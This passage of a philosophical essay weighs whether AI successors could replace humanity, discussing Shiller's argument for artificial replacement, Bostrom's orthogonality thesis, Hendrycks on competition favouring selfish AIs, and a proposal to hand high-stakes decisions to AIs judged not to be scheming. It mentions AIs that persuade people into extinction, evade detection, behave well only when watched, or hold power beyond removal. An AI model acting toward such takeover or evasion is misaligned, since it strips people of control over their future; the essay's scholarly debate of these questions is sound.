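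Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such machines could also make the lives of people alive today more meaningful, partly by giving us a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after ours. In Scheffler's infertile world, the woman who had worked for fairer courts might still see a point in her work if she expected conscious machines to run those courts and care whether they were fair.

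If machines that reason morally but feel nothing replaced humans, the instrumental value of impartial moral reasoning would survive as long as there were creatures to help. A sick fox would be just as well off with a vet that felt nothing. If the machines were alone, they might have nobody to benefit, although Mogensen notes that some philosophers think preferences can matter morally even when nobody feels them. Their reasoning is less likely to be valuable for its own sake. Sidgwick and Rashdall disagreed about pleasure, but both looked for value in conscious life. On Hurka's theory, wanting someone's pain to stop is good, and a machine's wants might qualify if Semler is right that wants needn't be felt. But a galaxy of machines that keep their promises to one another, where nobody feels anything, doesn't seem much better than an empty one.

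**Indifferent AI.** Torres points out that even a machine that killed everybody could be "humanity" in Bostrom's sense, because it would be intelligent and come from Earth. Bostrom wouldn't welcome such a machine, since he also counts the permanent loss of our potential for a desirable future as an existential catastrophe. For someone who values moral reasoning, this successor could be worse than none, because another moral species could evolve if Earth were left empty, but a machine that took over the whole planet might prevent that.

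### How we go and who comes next

Torres sorts views about extinction by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. *Further-loss views* add that being extinct is bad because of what the world then lacks. *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of their defenders condemn killing people to bring it about.

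The claim about moral reasoning is a further-loss view. Torres mostly favours an equivalence view, which judges extinction by how it happens. On this view, the murder of eight billion people would be appalling even if saints later replaced the killers, and a peaceful, voluntary extinction wouldn't be bad even if nobody came after us.

In one of Torres's examples, a superintelligent AI persuades everyone to stop having children. Equivalence theorists have no objection if its arguments are good. The case should be harder for someone who values the human capacity for moral reasoning. If the arguments were good, people would be ending that capacity by using it well, as Handfield thinks the last generations should. If the AI merely exploited people's weaknesses, their moral reasoning would have failed while they were still alive.

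### An argument for replacing ourselves

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that once we can design artificial creatures who have much better lives than ours and use resources better, we should arrange our own extinction to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation might instead have fewer human children and create more artificial ones. He calls replacement the "good and decent" thing to do, but doesn't say that we would be obliged to do it.

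Shiller assumes that we will be able to make minds like ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that we could fairly easily leave out ageing, cruelty and prejudice. His main moral principle is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we would sacrifice comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist. Because land, energy and materials are limited, he concludes that we should use them to support the better lives.

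Shiller defends the principle by starting from most people's belief that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own profit. But our energy choices also affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people living in the damaged world might never have existed otherwise, so we wouldn't have made those particular people worse off. Shiller infers that wrecking the climate would be wrong because we would be choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one. If that is a reason not to harm the future, he thinks it is equally a reason to improve it.

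One objection is that human weaknesses give our lives depth. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever weaknesses improved a life, even gambling problems, and that we are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the best ones by luck. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. He answers that our bodies are hard to modify and need a great deal of farmland.

His assumption about consciousness is riskier. Shiller himself says it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds. Suppose an artificial life is worth three times as much as a human one if it is conscious and nothing if it isn't, and we are 60% sure that it is. Replacing everyone would then multiply expected value by 1.8, but with a 40% chance that nobody would ever feel anything again. Replacing only half the population would avoid that risk and still multiply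 expected value by 1.4.

Shiller's principle also compares lives by their well-being. He imagines successors who are caring, respectful and wise, but the principle would favour creatures with no moral sense if their lives were slightly happier. Someone who accepts the value premise would want moral reasoning to be a design requirement.

Shiller allows that under his proposal we could still keep a token number of people in small communities for the sake of diversity, which would also preserve the human practice of moral argument. But these people would depend on the machines' goodwill, and their arguments might have no more effect than those of the disempowered humans Kulveit and colleagues describe.

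### Whether intelligence brings morality with it

Shiller assumes that we will choose our successors' character. If we don't, Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, published in 2012, is a reason not to count on sufficiently intelligent machines discovering morality for themselves. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve things, can go with more or less any final goal. A machine could have enormous skill of this kind and have the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

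The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), quotes an argument for something similar from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. A machine that is wrong about how much weight a bridge can bear will find out when the bridge collapses, but one that values paperclips more than people could go on doing so forever without a comparable warning.

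Moral realists can accept the orthogonality thesis and still say that the machine has a reason to care about people but fails to see it, as they say about Nadia's cold cousin Carl. A Kantian might add that such a machine isn't fully rational. But Bostrom's claim concerns intelligence in his narrower sense, and a machine could lack what Kantians call reason and still be very good at achieving its goals.

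The thesis doesn't establish how likely an indifferent successor is. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of moral argument, so their goals needn't be a random selection from all possible goals. But this makes moral concern more likely only if models learn to care about the moral considerations in that writing as well as to reproduce the arguments.

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, sets out three things we would have to believe in order to rely on smarter AI being good to us:

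1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know what is moral will act on it, rather than on other considerations.

Hendrycks thinks all three claims might be true but that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on them. Even if the first is true, the second could be false. A utilitarian AI might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them would create more pleasure. A Kantian AI wouldn't lie to us or kill us, but it might not care whether our lives went well. People who imagine themselves behind Rawls's veil of ignorance rarely consider that they might turn out to be cows, and an AI that followed Rawls might likewise leave humans out of its social contract.

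Hendrycks asks whether humans would be safe, and his second premise matters less to whether moral reasoning would survive. If the utilitarian AI that replaced us had all four abilities, the capacity for impartial moral reasoning would still exist.

Even if moral AIs replaced humans, they might not stay moral. Hendrycks's main argument is that competition favours selfish machines. A company whose AI aims only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than a company whose AI never breaks it. If AIs design their own successors, many generations could pass in minutes, and AIs that spent effort on anything except spreading would become a smaller share of the population. A civilisation of conscientious machines might therefore turn into an indifferent one without anybody choosing that.

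Natural selection also produced us. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that moral insight comes with other kinds of reasoning, selection for clever machines might produce it again. But if morality grows out of mutual need, as Tomasello suggests, machines that needed each other but not us could at first have a morality that covers only their own kind.

### When to trust a successor's values

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2018 which AIs would make good successors. He separated this from whether an AI's own interests matter, since a crocodile's pain matters but nobody would want crocodiles to run the world. Christiano thought that people who expect to be happy with whatever AI does are comparing AI to the children we raise. He argued that it would be just as accurate to compare AI to the corporations we create, and to imagine an automated soft-drinks company spreading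 through space, pursuing its own version of profit.

He also thought a successor might deserve trust even if we hadn't designed its values. Suppose we simulated evolution on a computer until a civilisation appeared, and watched how it behaved. We might let it take over from us if it would do the same for others in our position. Its art and customs might be incomprehensible to us, but its willingness to apply one rule to itself and to strangers would be evidence of impartial reasoning. It would also have to be careful about whom it trusted, since a civilisation that handed power to anybody who asked might hand it to a tyrant. The test would be hard to carry out, because a civilisation that suspected it was being watched might behave well only for that reason.

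Carlsmith worries that we may be setting a standard that most humans would fail too. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so a future missing just one of them could be almost worthless. Without boredom, for example, people might repeat a single perfect experience forever. Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would be content with that, or with a lifetime of pleasant illusions inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, giving these friends complete control of the future could be about as disastrous as giving it to the paperclip machine. An even stricter person might distrust everyone else, and then the person he would become after reading a persuasive book.

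Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would create something far better than paperclips, and he is wary of judging anyone by what would happen if they rebuilt the universe to suit themselves. He also doesn't assume that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. He is sceptical of moral realism, so he can't count on independent moral truths to make people's values converge.

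Even if we can't require successors to agree with us about everything, we can ask how they change their minds. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes this central to a plan for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions. The pseudonymous blogger argues that AIs could be more virtuous and capable than people, and fast enough to deal with rapid technological change. But the blogger says we should first have strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming. They should also be good at moral philosophy, ready to revise their values for good reasons, and otherwise stable in what they want. Finally, they should be far more intelligent than we are and have a record of good decisions about smaller matters, such as running a company.

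Bentham's Bulldog compares the plan to electing representatives, who also make decisions for us. But voters can remove a bad representative at the next election, whereas people might be unable to remove AIs that controlled the legal system. The comparison with later generations is better, since they take over from us and we have no veto. Even so, we know much more about how children turn out than about what AIs would be like in power.

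The plan wouldn't require humans to disappear. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of nearby resources while AIs decide what to do with distant parts of space. People could still use good arguments to influence the AIs, if the AIs really did respond to them.

### Loyalty to our own kind

Williams thought it reasonable to care about human beings simply because they are human. Grau explains that Williams distinguished this attitude from racism. Racists who try to justify themselves usually invent supporting facts, such as differences in intelligence, whereas people who say "it's a human being" when someone is trapped in a burning house don't seem to need a further reason. Williams admitted that this didn't rule out the attitude being a prejudice, but he argued that concern for humans is at least as basic to our ethics as anything we could use to justify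 it.

Bernard Williams imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are. They conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or perhaps removed us altogether. Williams asks which side we should be on. He compares people who resist with members of an ethnic group who defend their way of life against outsiders. He thinks loyalty to one's species is an intelligible ethical idea, as loyalty to an ethnic group is, though he recognizes how much violence and lying such loyalties have caused.

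Singer answers that we should be on whichever side is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would decide to remove our species, but if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should accept it. The philosopher Julian Savulescu says that self-interest could justify fighting back, even if doing so were immoral. Grau objects that this does not answer Williams, who was asking whether a *moral* case for resistance could avoid relying on loyalty to humans.

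In most versions of the story, the aliens kill people or rewrite their minds without permission. People have a strong complaint against anyone who does this, and Scanlon could explain that complaint without mentioning species. The objection would be just as strong if humans were invading the aliens' planet. An objection to replacement needs to appeal to loyalty only if nobody is wronged in this way.

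It is also unclear whom the loyalty covers. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon rather than carbon. He thinks we wouldn't much care, and concludes that species membership is morally arbitrary. Grau replies that the case shows only that biologists' definitions don't matter, because we would go on regarding our silicon neighbours as human in the ordinary sense. That seems right, but it makes the ordinary sense of "human" quite flexible. If a silicon neighbour can be human in that sense, perhaps an uploaded Nadia can be too. Loyalty to our own kind would then give us less reason to insist on human bodies than Finneron-Burns supposes.

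### If they reasoned better than we do

Suppose our successors are conscious and reason impartially better than we do. They would never have kept slaves or built factory farms. Over two centuries people freely choose to have fewer children, until the last human dies in old age among friends. On the final-value view there seems to be nothing to regret, since there is more moral reasoning than ever and it is better. On the instrumental view the change is an improvement, because animals such as foxes are better off.

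Someone who still thinks that something has been lost might be appealing to loyalty, which is a partial reason, but they could also have an impartial reason to conserve what exists. A woman from Peru with no connection to Venice can want it to survive, and can recognise that a better city elsewhere wouldn't fully make up for its loss. If Cohen is right that existing valuable things give us reasons to keep them, our successors should recognise those reasons too. Since they would be better at moral reasoning than we are, they might ask us to have more children. Shiller's small communities might be enough to satisfy them, though a few well-kept streets wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to preserve Venice.

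There could also be a practical reason to keep humans. If the successors all had the same design, they might share a blind spot that none of them could detect but a human might, as Nadia's brother noticed the flaw in her rule about friends. This reason is impartial because it depends on what is good for everyone. It would be weaker if the successors were varied enough to correct one another.

Suppose the minds that replace us are varied enough and have kept everything about the human tradition that an outsider could value. If we still want *humans* to carry it on, our reason is partial. This is awkward for anyone who values humans chiefly because they can reason impartially, but it is consistent, because impartial reasoning requires us to count others' claims and doesn't require us to ignore our own. Humanity's claim is weaker than yours in Parfit's shipwreck, since a peaceful replacement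 kills nobody. Still, a couple might prefer raising a human child to creating a wiser artificial one, and even Shiller accepts that they may have a right to make that choice.
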